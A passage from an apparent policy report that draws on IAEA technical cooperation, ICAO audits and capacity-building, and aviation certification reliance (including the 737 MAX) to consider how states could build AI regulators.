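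The 31% describes who was in the delegations, not what they achieved. A shipowner may have been there to explain engines to a diplomat. But a count of states would have recorded all of these delegations as ordinary government participation. States on a frontier AI committee would be more tempted to borrow a company's experts, since companies employ most of the people who have trained frontier models. A small state would have few ways to fill its seat other than accepting a developer's offer of a free specialist. Publishing each delegate's employer would at least let other delegations see where the advice came from.

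### Why the largest country does not always win

ISO and IEC give each country one member body. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli used surveys of companies in the United States and Europe to study who influences the standards these organizations set. American companies tended to have less influence than the size of their market would suggest. They often heard about proposals later than their European competitors and were less successful in changing them.

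Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how each side organises itself at home. In a typical European country, a single national body collects companies' views and takes an agreed position abroad. The United States has hundreds of standards organisations, many of them competing, and only a loose system for coordinating them. American engineers knew as much as anyone, but their knowledge reached the committee too late or in several contradictory versions.

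The surveys measure only how much influence companies believed they had, and a company that lost an argument on its merits may blame the system. All the countries compared were rich, so the result is weak evidence about a state that has neither engineers nor a way to coordinate them. The result is consistent with what happened with the IAEA guide on reactor design. Germany graded each of its comments by relevance, which suggests that someone collected and sorted them before sending them to Vienna. Germany was giving up nuclear power, but it had an organised regulator and is more prominent in the record than most countries that were keeping nuclear power.

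Coordination also costs less than building a frontier AI industry, and small states can share the expense. Fifteen European countries do this at ICAO, in one group of eight and another of seven, each of which nominates one air navigation commissioner. The group of seven includes Iceland and Estonia, which would struggle to spare a specialist for three nine-week sessions a year. A similar group of ten governments elsewhere could employ four or five people to read every draft AI standard and submit comments for them. The governments would first have to agree on what they wanted, and a country with a frontier developer might want something different from its neighbours.

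## What IAEA technical cooperation has achieved

States need trained people to read draft standards and apply finished ones, and the IAEA has helped its members train them for decades. Its technical cooperation programme offers equipment, courses, placements abroad and visits from experts. In 2024 the programme served 151 countries and territories, including 36 of the least developed, according to the IAEA.

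Only part of this work is meant for regulators. Health, food and safety were the largest areas of spending in 2025, according to a European Union statement published by EEAS (2026), the EU's diplomatic service. Many projects, for instance, help hospitals run radiotherapy machines or help ministries breed sterile insects to suppress pests.

### Help in exchange for safeguards

Article II of the IAEA's Statute, its 1957 founding treaty, requires the agency to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy and to try to ensure that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made both tasks part of a larger exchange in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, states with nuclear technology promised to help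 others use it peacefully.

Donors and recipients have long disagreed about how important the IAEA's technical assistance is relative to its safeguards. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety*, a 1997 report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the main donors considered safeguards the agency's most important function, while most developing countries thought assistance was just as important. The disagreement continued at the IAEA's Board in June 2026, where G-77 (2026), a group that speaks for developing countries, called the transfer of nuclear technology the agency's "main statutory function".

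The exchange is also less strict than it sounds. India, Israel and Pakistan have received assistance without joining the NPT, according to a GAO summary in Iran Watch's *Report on Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009). Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States then listed as sponsors of terrorism, received more than $55 million between 1997 and 2007. GAO told Congress in 2011 that the vast majority of projects had not involved sensitive nuclear materials or technology.

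The G-77 opposes any conditions on assistance beyond the existing rules, and it rejects making nuclear security a prerequisite. An AI body that offered help only to states that had adopted its standards could expect the same objection. Strict conditions might also be self-defeating, because a country that cannot yet apply a standard may need the help to do so.

### A project in Uzbekistan

Projects run in two-year cycles. A government first agrees with the IAEA on a Country Programme Framework, a medium-term plan that identifies where nuclear techniques could serve national priorities. An official called the national liaison officer then coordinates the country's requests.

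Each request starts as a short concept and becomes a "programme note". The IAEA asked for notes for the 2028–2029 cycle by 31 May 2026, 19 months before the cycle begins. It advised governments to use their previous allocation as a guide to the budget for new projects. This keeps requests realistic, but it could hold back a country whose needs have suddenly grown, for instance one that has just created a regulator. Detailed design for the cycle then began on 1 June 2026, according to IAEA's *Welcome to the Preparation of the 2026-2027 TC Programme* (2026).

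The Board of Governors then approves the programme. For 2024–2025 it approved five national projects in Uzbekistan, which is developing a nuclear industry. The projects' aims included stronger rules for supervising that industry, according to Kun.uz's *IAEA Board of Governors approved five national projects of Uzbekistan*.

According to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025), the agency placed 13 people from Uzbekistan abroad in 2024 as fellows, who train at a foreign institution, or as scientific visitors, who make shorter trips. Another 17 attended training courses. Foreign experts carried out 11 assignments for the country, and Uzbekistan filled 37 places at project meetings. These figures include regional projects and cover medicine and farming as well as regulation.

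Equipment can be harder to deliver than training. The G-77 complains that some states delay or refuse exports of equipment for projects, and that visa restrictions keep out experts and trainees from developing countries. An AI programme that tried to supply advanced chips would also run into export controls.

At the end of the year, the IAEA reports how much of each budget it has spent or committed. The figure for Uzbekistan was 85.8% of about €633,000, close to the 86.0% for the whole programme. A high rate shows that courses took place and suppliers received orders, but not whether inspectors learned to do better inspections.

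Many of the teachers come from countries that also receive assistance. Of the 1,864 experts and lecturers in 2024, 51% came from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, or Latin America. Morocco hosted 112 fellows and scientific visitors, more than any country except Austria, where the IAEA has its headquarters and laboratories. The United States hosted 51. Morocco has no power reactors, so a country can evidently train people from its region without the most advanced technology, although the nuclear field took several decades to reach this point.

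### Who pays

The IAEA expects to have €129.1 million for technical cooperation in 2026, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). This includes €92.1 million in core project funding, €35.0 million in extra donations, and €2.0 million that recipients pay towards their own projects. The regular budget, which members must fund, separately provides €31.1 million for managing the programme and €171.4 million for nuclear verification.

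Most of the project money comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund, to which contributions are voluntary. The IAEA gives each member a target share based on its ability to pay. In 2024, 111 of 177 members paid their share in full, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing, yet the fund received 95.0% of its €96 million target. The shortfall was small because most of the 50 had tiny shares, such as The Gambia's €960. Spain was the large exception, with a share of nearly €2 million. Payments reached 99.6% of the target in 2025, according to the G-77.

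The fund is therefore more reliable than the word "voluntary" suggests, but it depends heavily on the United States and China, which together supplied 41% of the payments in 2024. An AI fund that divided contributions in a similar way would depend on the same two governments. Either government could stop paying without breaking any rule if it objected to how the standards body treated its country's companies.

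Donations outside the fund have grown faster than the fund itself. They nearly tripled between 2015 and 2024, from €11.9 million to €34.1 million, and now make up a quarter of the programme's resources. Donors can direct this money to causes they like, such as cancer care. The G-77 argues that these donations are too unpredictable to replace the fund, and it noted with concern that new donations fell in 2025.

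Compulsory dues would not necessarily solve the problem. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* expresses strong concern that members still owed €124.2 million of the IAEA's regular budget for 2025, or nearly a third of it. By that measure, members have recently paid into the voluntary fund more promptly than into the compulsory budget.

### Three phases before a first reactor

For countries that want nuclear power, the IAEA combines its help with a method called the Milestones approach. A country goes through three phases, each of which ends at a milestone:

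1. It studies nuclear power until it can make an informed decision.
2. It prepares the laws, institutions and staff it needs before it can invite bids or negotiate a contract.
3. It builds the plant and gets ready to operate it.

At each milestone the country examines 19 infrastructure issues, including its national position, regulatory framework, workforce, financing and plans for radioactive waste. The IAEA's *Milestones Approach* assigns the work to three organisations: a government body that coordinates the programme, an owner or operator that runs the plant, and a competent, independent regulator.

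A government can ask for an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review, in which IAEA staff and outside experts discuss its progress on all 19 issues. Some of the experts have worked in newcomer countries. John Haddad, who has led some of these reviews, was previously director of infrastructure at Jordan's atomic energy commission, according to the slides for *Developing National Nuclear Infrastructure* (Haddad, 2025).

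The IAEA estimates that a country takes about 10 to 15 years to go from first considering nuclear power to operating a plant (quoted in Publicnow, 2024). People sometimes count these years from the decision to build, which makes the process look slower than the IAEA estimates. The figure is only a rough guide because the average excludes countries that give up.

The method makes progress conditional on having a regulator, so a country should have legal powers and trained staff in place before it has a reactor to oversee. An AI body could borrow this feature directly. In most countries, citizens were using frontier AI models before any regulator existed, but a milestone could still apply to a step that a government controls, such as licensing its first very large data centre.

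### The United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam

The United Arab Emirates shows how quickly a country can build a nuclear regulator when it has plenty of money. It set up the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) in 2009. That December, the country ordered four reactors for a site at Barakah from a South Korean group led by the power company KEPCO. FANR had 17 staff in its first year, according to its own slides. Its first director general, William Travers, had held the most senior staff post at the US nuclear regulator.

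Such a small authority could not easily have reviewed a new reactor design from scratch. But Barakah's reactors were based on two units at Shin-Kori in South Korea, which the Korean regulator had already reviewed. FANR used the Korean review and focused on the differences, such as the hotter climate and the UAE's requirements. It licensed construction of the first two units in July 2012, less than three years after its founding.

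FANR kept hiring foreigners while it trained Emiratis. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the authority had 202 employees at one stage, 77 of them foreign. Foreigners made up 43% of the staff in its operations division but only 17% of its administrators, so the authority depended on them most for technical work. Its slides describe scholarships, postings to other organisations and a programme for trainee engineers with about 30 graduates. Rasheed's *76% of UAE's nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis* later put the staff at 254, which implies about 193 Emiratis and 61 foreigners, compared with 125 and 77 earlier.

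FANR now routinely oversees a large plant, and carried out 47 inspections at Barakah in 2024. The UAE, which at first relied on another regulator's review, has also gained a seat on the Commission on Safety Standards, where it helps review the IAEA's standards. In May 2026 a drone strike damaged an electrical installation at Barakah, and the plant needed its backup diesel generators. Gulf Today's *IAEA chief praises UAE nuclear safety and incident resilience* (2026) reports that the IAEA's Director General later praised the country's nuclear safety and resilience. The plant's designers and operators deserve at least as much of that credit as FANR does.

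FANR still looks abroad for help with new technology. Its head told The Korea Times that cooperation with advanced countries such as South Korea would be very important in developing rules for small modular reactors, a newer type of plant (*UAE eyes closer ties with Korea beyond Barakah nuclear plant*, 2025).

Viet Nam has moved more slowly. Its legislature approved two nuclear plants in 2009, the year the UAE founded FANR. Viet Nam had passed the first milestone and was working towards the second when the government cancelled the plants in 2016, mostly because of their cost. It revived the plan in 2024. The energy-efficiency website Tietkiemnangluong reported a Vietnamese estimate that each phase could take 10 to 15 years, as long as the IAEA expects for all three together.

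The IAEA's figures for 2024 suggest that a lack of technical cooperation doesn't explain the difference.

| In 2024 | United Arab Emirates | Viet Nam |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the Technical Cooperation Fund | €586,560 | €85,440 |
| IAEA budget for national projects | €183,448 | €636,185 |
| Assignments by foreign experts | 15 | 15 |
| Fellows and scientific visitors sent abroad | 1 | 26 |
| People sent on training courses | 3 | 35 |

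Viet Nam had more than three times the UAE's project budget and sent far more people for training. These figures are from a single year long after 2009, so they don't show how much help each country had when it was starting out. But even the larger budget is small compared with the cost of a regulator with 200 staff. The UAE followed IAEA advice in setting up its programme, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the United Arab Emirates*, and then paid for most of what it needed with its own money.

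A cancelled programme also wastes some of the training. Engineers trained to license a reactor will probably look for other work if the reactor is never built, and the country may have to train their successors years later. AI regulators would face the same risk if a government funded a testing team in response to one alarming model and then lost interest.

### Knowing whether the training worked

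After nearly seventy years, it is still hard to tell how much the programme has improved national regulators. The IAEA publishes detailed counts of fellows, experts and money spent, but much less about the abilities recipients gained.

Auditors and donors have pressed for better management. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009) concluded that the programme needed stronger oversight to address management challenges as well as proliferation risks. The United States had a direct interest because it paid about a quarter of the programme's budget. In June 2026 the EU was still encouraging the IAEA to avoid duplication and prioritise among its projects, though it also noted efforts to use verifiable indicators of results and sustainability.

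The IAEA has responded in part by developing pilot knowledge tests and follow-up surveys of participants to try to measure learning directly. Testing participants before and after a course would be clearly better than counting attendance. Surveys are weaker evidence because people tend to speak well of a trip they didn't pay for, but a survey a year later can at least show whether a trainee still works for the regulator. On the agency's finances and performance more broadly, the EU reports that the IAEA's secretariat accepted all of the external auditor's recommendations for 2025.

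One internal evaluation, which covered human health in Europe and Central Asia, found large differences across the region in the quality and sustainability of medical services that use radiation, according to EEAS's *EU Statement IAEA Technical Assistance and Cooperation Committee*. The EU concluded from it that the IAEA's practice of basing projects on each country's needs had worked overall. That is moderately encouraging, but a regulator is harder to evaluate than a cancer clinic because its main job is to prevent accidents, and prevented accidents are harder to count than treated patients.

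Recipients and donors also want different things from evaluation. The G-77 considers the existing criteria for screening and evaluating projects sufficient. It accepts measurable objectives but does not want donors to reorder national priorities by tying projects to global development goals. Australia, a donor, wants resources to go mainly to the countries with the greatest development needs (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 3*, 2026). Under the present system, even China had a project budget of about €863,000 in 2024, while it paid €13.9 million into the fund.

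Before training a regulator's staff, an AI programme could test them with a developer's safety report containing several planted errors, such as an evaluation that used too little computing power to reveal a model's abilities. A year later, it could give them a different report and compare how many errors they found each time. To separate the effect of training from other changes, the programme could train staff from half of the eligible countries first and test staff from all of them. The tests would cost little compared with the training, and they would produce evidence that the IAEA's programme mostly lacks.

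### Ten years for a regulator, a few months for a model

FANR issued its first operating licence in February 2020, ten years and five months after its founding. Developers release new frontier models every few months. If a developer released one every four months, it would release about 31 in the time FANR took to issue that licence.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to FANR because much of the decade went into building the plant, and the project finished about four years late. The time to its first construction licence, 34 months, better measures how long a new authority needs before it can make a serious technical decision. At the same pace, a developer would release eight models in those 34 months. The gap remains large even for an authority with a rich government and borrowed expertise.

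The design at Barakah also stayed much the same while FANR learned about it. A nuclear inspector can spend years learning one reactor type and use that knowledge for decades, but an AI evaluator's knowledge of a particular model may be out of date within a year. A regulator's legal powers and budget would last much longer, as would its habit of inspecting without warning and its staff's willingness to contradict a powerful firm. A new AI regulator could therefore begin with rules that don't depend on the details of each model, such as duties to report incidents and protect model weights, and rely on a foreign institute to test for dangerous capabilities.

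The IAEA's project cycle would be too slow for much of this work. A government that submitted a note in May 2026 would wait until January 2028 for its project to begin. By then, a developer that releases a model every four months would have released four or five more. The IAEA can approve projects outside the cycle, and it has discussed one for the Palestinian territories. An AI programme would need to do this routinely, for example through a standing fund that could send two evaluators to a ministry within weeks.

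It would also have trouble finding evaluators. FANR could recruit 77 foreigners because nuclear regulators had been training people for half a century. If ten countries each wanted that many foreign AI specialists, they would need 770, more than seven times the technical staff of about 100 at Britain's AI Security Institute. Money is also tight by comparison. The IAEA's annual funding for technical cooperation worldwide is roughly equal to Britain's extra £120 million for its institute.

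The exchange behind the IAEA's programme would also be hard to copy. Governments controlled much of the nuclear technology they promised to share, whereas companies own the frontier models and most of the chips. An AI body could offer training from public institutes, but it would need developers' agreement to offer early access to their models.

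## What ICAO's capacity-building has achieved

ICAO scores its members' regulators, so anyone can compare a state's effective implementation (EI) score before and after it received help. The IAEA gives no such scores, which makes it hard to tell whether its training works. Some states' EI scores have risen by 20 points or more within a few years. It is much harder to tell why they rose, because a state may hire advisers, rehearse for an audit and face the threat of an airline ban all in the same period.

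### Who pays for the help

No Country Left Behind is ICAO's effort to help states meet its standards. It covers many activities and is not a single fund. In 2025, ICAO worked with 137 states and 12 international organisations on 109 projects, trained more than 30,000 people and awarded 979 fellowships.

Few of the projects are aid in the usual sense. According to ICAO's *Programme de renforcement des capacités et de mise en œuvre de l’OACI* (2025), its projects in 2022–2024 were worth $297.4 million, 98.0% of which came from governments paying for their own projects. Donors gave $5.8 million over the three years, including $4.4 million from the UN Environment Programme. Airbus and Boeing gave nearly half of the rest.

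| What the projects paid for, 2022–2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $159.9 million | 53.8% |
| Experts and other staff | $88.5 million | 29.8% |
| Subcontracted work | $41.9 million | 14.1% |
| Training | $3.8 million | 1.3% |
| Other | $3.3 million | 1.1% |

Under a 2006 agreement, ICAO helps Afghanistan's transport ministry buy aviation equipment and services, and the Afghan government pays. The project is typical of the largest category in ICAO's *Capacity Development and Implementation Project Summaries* (2025). A ministry that rarely buys radar may well need such help, but buying equipment doesn't train anyone to inspect airlines.

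The 1.3% for training leaves out most of ICAO's courses, which a separate fund finances through fees. About 91,000 people attended ICAO-recognised courses between 2016 and 2024. Training centres in ICAO's TRAINAIR PLUS network develop and teach many of these courses. The network had 146 members and partners from 85 states in 2025. Governments sometimes sponsor places. For example, China paid $2 million, or about $2,300 per person, for 38 sessions that trained 865 people, mostly managers at aviation authorities.

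ICAO also sells "iPacks", standard packages of expert advice, training and guidance on a single task, such as certifying aerodromes. It has launched more than 200 of them, in over 100 countries. One iPack prepares a state for a USOAP audit, so ICAO sells help with an audit that it also conducts. This isn't necessarily improper, since the preparation may leave a regulator with better procedures, but it makes a higher score harder to interpret.

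The office that runs the projects must cover its own costs, which ICAO estimates takes about $120 million of work a year. The office charges a percentage of each project's value, so a large equipment order brings in far more than a short course for inspectors.

The donor funds that could help states unable to pay are small. In 2025, ICAO spent 1.7 million Canadian dollars from its safety fund, 1.2 million from its capacity-building fund and only 168,000 from the fund for its African safety plan. It had estimated that it needed 12.6 million for implementation support that year. In its appeal for 2026–2028, ICAO (2025) warned that safety oversight in vulnerable states would remain underdeveloped without timely investment.

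### Audit findings and the projects that follow

ICAO uses audit findings to decide what help to offer. It looks for common problems that its courses don't cover, and checks them against accident data, reports from regional safety groups and states' own corrective action plans. A state can also use its own findings to choose help. If auditors find that it has no procedure for certifying aerodromes, for example, it can order the iPack on that subject.

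However, an audit finding doesn't come with funding. Projects start when a government asks for one and proceed once it has approved the funding, so most of the spending goes where governments can pay. The table compares each region's share of the spending with the change in its audit score, which is a simple average of the eight critical elements in ICAO's regional results.

| Region | Share of project spending, 2022–2024 | Change in average score, 2014–2024 |
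|---|---|---|
| Americas | 79.1% | −1 point in North and Central America and the Caribbean, +3 in South America |
| Africa | 9.7% | +19 points in both African regions |
| Middle East | 8.1% | +10 points |
| Asia and Pacific | 2.2% | +5 points |
| Europe | 0.9% | +5 points |

Africa improved most with less than a tenth of the money, while the Americas received most of it and hardly improved. The periods differ, but the Americas also had by far the largest share from 2016 to 2021. ICAO's help may still be useful. African states had more room to improve because they started from an average of about 43%, and they also get help from other donors. Most of the spending in the table bought equipment and services, which do little for an audit score. The total budget is therefore a poor measure of how much ICAO does to improve regulators, and an AI body that reported only its total spending would give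 its members little idea of how much it was helping their regulators improve.

Auditors also find problems faster than states resolve them. In 2025, ICAO identified 2,862 findings and closed 985. Some of the new findings probably repeat old ones, because a full audit covers every subject again.

### Small states that share inspectors

Some states are too small to employ a specialist in every subject ICAO audits. They can set up a regional safety oversight organisation, which does part of the work for all its members. The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority, for example, oversees safety for five island states, among them Grenada and Saint Lucia. ICAO sent missions to the authority in 2022 and 2023 to check what it had corrected, so ICAO did not have to visit five separate regulators.

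States that share a regional safety body still need their own staff. Each state remains responsible for safety under the Chicago Convention, and ICAO points out that each needs enough people to deal with the regional body and act on the information it provides. For an island with two or three aviation officials, that is much more realistic than a full inspectorate.

Similar organisations exist in Central America, West Africa, East Africa and the Pacific, but there is little evidence yet of how good they are. ICAO scores them through a voluntary programme, in which they pay for their own assessments. Three pilot assessments took place before the pandemic, and the first under the revised programme followed in October 2024. It covered only the general arrangements and airworthiness work of the East African Community's safety agency. ICAO planned another assessment by the end of 2026, for a body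 that serves several African states and Madagascar. It also plans a simpler fee to encourage more organisations to take part.

### Pressure from foreign regulators

A weak regulator can limit the business of a country's airlines abroad. Since 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has rated the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States. Its inspectors look at a country's laws, the authority's funding and staff, and especially how the authority oversees flights to the United States, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation. A country that meets ICAO's standards is in Category 1. If it falls to Category 2, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers.

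The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban a single airline, or every airline from a country whose regulator it doesn't trust. Countries can get off the list, as Gabon did, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

A regulator can earn a top rating and later lose it, as Indonesia's did. The FAA downgraded Indonesia from Category 1, its top rating, in 2007, the same year the EU banned all Indonesian airlines. Indonesia regained Category 1 in 2016, as Flight Safety Foundation reported, and the EU lifted its last bans on Indonesian airlines in 2018. Indonesia therefore took about a decade to recover its reputation, even though its airlines were losing business in the meantime.

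Both schemes give airlines a reason to lobby their own government for a better regulator. A finance ministry that has ignored a shortage of inspectors for years may pay for more once the national airline loses a route to Paris. But the pressure is much weaker on countries whose airlines don't plan to fly to Europe or the United States.

Publicity adds to the pressure. In March 2006, the heads of the world's aviation authorities agreed to make the public more aware of safety deficiencies and their costs, hoping governments would then comply faster. Rosenkrans (2008) describes a public website that resulted. Good audit scores may also be worth money. Three South African lawyers, Nagiah, Geldenhuys and Laher, write that foreign authorities rely on audit results when negotiating air services agreements, and that good oversight makes companies more willing to lease and finance aircraft. They don't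 estimate the size of the benefit.

### Nigeria, Oman and South Africa

The following three states have reported higher scores in recent years.

| State | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 70.12% (2023) | 91.45% (2026) |
| Oman | 60.47% (2020) | 95.95% (undated, probably 2023 or 2024) |
| South Africa | 91.23% (2023) | 95.12% (2026, preliminary) |

Oman made the largest gain, rising from 133rd place in the world to fifth. Its score for air navigation rose from 50% to 97.27%, according to Oman Observer's *Oman ranked 5th globally for implementing air safety measures*. The head of its regulator credited a new aviation law, a reorganisation of the sector and the recruitment of skilled people from Oman and abroad. A government does most of these things with its own powers and money. In Nigeria's case, Logistafrica credits analysis of each problem's causes and corrective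 plans that ICAO had validated. Neither account separates the effect of ICAO's help from the state's own efforts.

The latest Nigerian and South African scores come from ICAO validation missions, which check a state's corrections but don't recheck the questions it already passed. A mission is therefore far more likely to raise a score than to lower it.

Suppose that 700 questions apply to a state and it passes 490 of them, which gives it a score of 70%. Three years later, a mission confirms that it has corrected 150 of its 210 failures:

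(490 + 150) ÷ 700 = 91.4%

But suppose that 30 of the original 490 answers are no longer satisfactory, perhaps because inspectors have left. The true score is then:

(490 − 30 + 150) ÷ 700 = 87.1%

The state has still improved a great deal, but by about four points less than its official score suggests. ICAO could detect much of this overstatement if each mission rechecked a random sample of earlier passes. It would expect to find about three of the lapsed answers in a sample of 50.

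Oman's figure of 95.95% may be stronger evidence. ICAO carried out a validation mission there in 2023 and a full audit in 2024. If the figure comes from the audit, it also covers the questions Oman had already passed.

States rarely advertise a fall, so the published success stories are a biased sample. ICAO's own figures for audits in 2022–2024 are less flattering. Scores rose in 25 cases, by an average of 11.16 points, and fell in 17, by an average of 16.98. The average change was therefore:

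(25 × 11.16 − 17 × 16.98) ÷ 42 ≈ −0.2 points

Over the ten years to 2024, the same calculation gives ICAO's published gain of 4.94 points. ICAO cites such gains as a sign that its audits help, but they don't appear in the most recent three years of audits. The pandemic may explain some of the declines, since it disrupted both airlines and their regulators, but regulators evidently don't keep improving just because ICAO keeps auditing them.

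Some of the declines were in countries that had been doing fairly well. In North and Central America and the Caribbean, the average score for resolving safety issues fell from 64.0% in 2014 to 56.6% in 2024, and the score for accident investigation fell from 64.3% to 55.0%.

### Do higher scores mean fewer accidents?

ICAO marked the audit programme's 25th anniversary with an analysis of its effect on safety. It took the lowest rate of fatal accidents in any year from 1975 to 1999 and used it to project how many accidents there would have been in each year up to 2024:

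projected accidents = lowest rate in 1975–1999 × that year's air traffic

The projected number of fatal accidents rose with traffic, but the actual number fell. ICAO attributes the difference to several efforts by states, the industry and itself, including the audits, but it also calls the programme's transparency "instrumental" in making aviation the safest mode of transport.

Choosing the lowest rate is cautious only if the rate would otherwise have stayed the same after 1999. But flying had been getting safer for decades as engines, navigation and training improved. If the accident rate had kept falling by 3% a year without audits, it would have been 53% lower after 25 years. The analysis would then have credited the audits and other safety efforts with preventing more than half of the projected accidents, even if the audits had prevented none. A fairer projection would continue the earlier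 downward trend. The analysis also uses worldwide figures, so it cannot show whether the states that improved their oversight had fewer accidents than the rest.

Studies that compare countries are more informative. ICAO reported early on that audit scores correlate with accident rates, according to Flight Safety Foundation. Spence's master's thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (2013), found that states complying more fully with international standards had lower fatality rates, regardless of their wealth or the size of their airline industry. A later version by Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, *International standardization compliance in aviation* (2015), used negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts of events that are usually rare but sometimes come in clusters. It again found a link between compliance and fatalities, and also found that fatality rates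 were associated with national income and population.

This is the best independent evidence that the standards matter, and it makes wealth less likely to be the whole explanation for the link between compliance and safety. But a government that runs its ministries well will probably have both a good aviation regulator and good airports, air traffic controllers and rescue services. Countries with more effective governments tend to get higher audit scores. Some of the apparent benefit of good oversight may therefore come from good government in general, which training inspectors cannot provide.

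The studies also compare different countries, whereas a donor wants to know what happens when one country improves. Nigeria, with a score of 91%, may not become as safe as a country that has scored 91% for twenty years. Accidents are too rare to settle this for a single state, because a small country can go many years without a fatal crash even with a weak regulator.

AeroSafety World notes from the 2017 safety report of IATA, the airlines' association, that deficient state oversight was among the most common contributing factors in accidents over five years. This makes it plausible that better regulators would prevent some crashes. However, a list of accidents leaves out the many flights that land safely under weak regulators.

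ICAO could test capacity-building better with data it already has. It knows which states bought an iPack on aerodromes and when, and it scores aerodromes separately from other audit areas. Suppose those states' aerodrome scores rose by 15 points on average, while their scores in areas without an iPack rose by 10. Outside pressure and better government should raise scores in all areas somewhat, so the iPack's own effect would be closer to 5 points than 15. Even 5 points would overstate the effect if states chose iPacks for areas they already meant to improve, as they might. The comparison would still be much more useful than a count of participants or a customer satisfaction survey.

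### Writing an audit for AI regulators

ICAO could draw its audit questions from the Chicago Convention, half a century of its own standards and manuals, and common industry safety practices. An AI body would have no comparable stock of rules. If it wrote detailed questions about how to evaluate a model, regulators might spend years learning to follow a method that researchers had already abandoned.

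Updating the questions is slow even in aviation. ICAO published new safety management questions at the end of 2024 and expected to start using them in July 2025, but they did not take effect until August 2026, after testing and auditor training.

Those questions are still the most promising part of USOAP for an AI body to copy. A safety management system is an airline's own method for finding and reducing risks, and the regulator has to judge whether it works. Several frontier AI developers have published similar plans for managing dangerous capabilities, and a regulator would need much the same skill to oversee them. An auditor could ask the regulator to show a case in which it had rejected a developer's safety evidence and to explain what the developer did next, and could keep asking this as new models came out.

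Many audit questions about the regulator itself would apply to AI with little change. An auditor can check whether a regulator has the legal power to demand documents, enough staff to read them and a procedure for imposing penalties, without knowing much about how AI models work. In aviation, states have found it much easier to pass laws than to enforce them, which suggests giving more weight to whether a regulator has used its powers than to whether it has them.

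The list of regulated activities would be harder to draw up. An airline needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, so a competent aviation regulator knows which airlines it oversees. An AI regulator can make a similar list of large data centres and perhaps of companies training frontier models, but it may not know who has downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards. For a country that trains no frontier models, an AI auditor could skip the questions about training, much as ICAO skips those about aircraft design, but it could rarely be sure that nobody there was modifying a model.

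Outside pressure would also work differently. The EU can put pressure on a country by banning its airlines from landing in Europe, but most countries have no frontier AI company to ban. The expert states would have to withhold something these countries want to import, such as advanced chips or access to the best models, as in the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose. That could give a government a strong reason to build a regulator, but it would also hurt hospitals and businesses that were not responsible for the regulator's failings. An airline ban falls mainly on the airlines and their passengers.

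The funding model would need to change most. Under ICAO's arrangement, a rich country with a weak AI regulator could buy advice quickly, as the oil-exporting Gulf states could in aviation. A poor country with the same audit findings would depend on donor funds. ICAO's safety fund spent the equivalent of about 9,000 Canadian dollars per member state in 2025, which is less than a month's pay for one AI evaluator at the salaries Britain offers.

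## When states rely on another state's regulator

A country that cannot afford its own AI evaluators may be able to rely on another country's. Aviation has worked this way for decades. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, so the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) usually certify them first. Brazil, Canada, China and Russia have also certified passenger jets of their own. Nearly every other country relies on one of these authorities, much as the UAE relied on South Korea's review of its reactor design.

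### How one certificate serves many countries

Several states share responsibility for the safety of an airliner:

1. The regulator in the state of design checks the design against its rules, through analysis and tests, and issues a type certificate. This covers the design, not any individual aircraft.
2. A state whose airlines want the aircraft either accepts that certificate or validates it. Validation means reviewing part of the evidence, usually on new features and on points where the two countries' rules differ.
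3. The state that registers an individual aircraft gives it a certificate of airworthiness.
4. The state that licenses the airline oversees its pilots, maintenance and flights.

Article 31 of ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) requires every aircraft on an international flight to have a certificate of airworthiness that its state of registry has issued or "rendered valid". The second option lets the state of registry adopt a certificate that another country issued. Article 33 obliges other members to recognise the certificate in either case. Sofema Aviation Services' *Article 33 of the Chicago Convention* explains that without this rule, an aircraft might need a new certificate from every country it flew into or over. The duty applies only if the certificate was issued or validated under rules that meet ICAO's minimum standards, which for airworthiness are in Annex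 8.

States can still refuse an aircraft they distrust. Article 1 of the Chicago Convention gives each state sovereignty over its airspace, and Article 9 allows it to ban flights temporarily for public safety if it treats the aircraft of all other countries alike.

Annex 8 also requires states to exchange information after certification. A country that registers its first aircraft of a type notifies the state of design, which must then send that country any general information it has found necessary to keep the type safe. The country can adopt this information directly or assess it and decide what to do. It must also ensure that fault reports reach the organisation that designed the aircraft.

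Relying on another state's regulator saves a great deal of work. The Boeing 737 MAX took nearly five years to certify, and two years later 59 airlines around the world were flying it.

### How the FAA certified the 737 MAX

Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in June 2012, and the FAA certified the first version in March 2017. EASA approved it the same year. Legally, the new certificate was an amendment to one from 1967, so Boeing did not have to show again that unaffected parts of the aircraft met the rules. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the work of an international panel, the FAA followed its procedure for changed designs, but the procedure did not sufficiently cover how all the changes worked together.

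One of the changes was MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. Boeing first designed it for a high-speed manoeuvre, then extended it to low-speed flight near a stall and made it much more aggressive. But some of the documents Boeing gave the FAA still described the earlier version.

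American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people in private companies, and most aviation regulators do something similar. The FAA initially let an authorised unit inside Boeing accept about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. It kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS at first, then delegated those to Boeing too. The Boeing unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and was also responsible for four other families of Boeing airliners.

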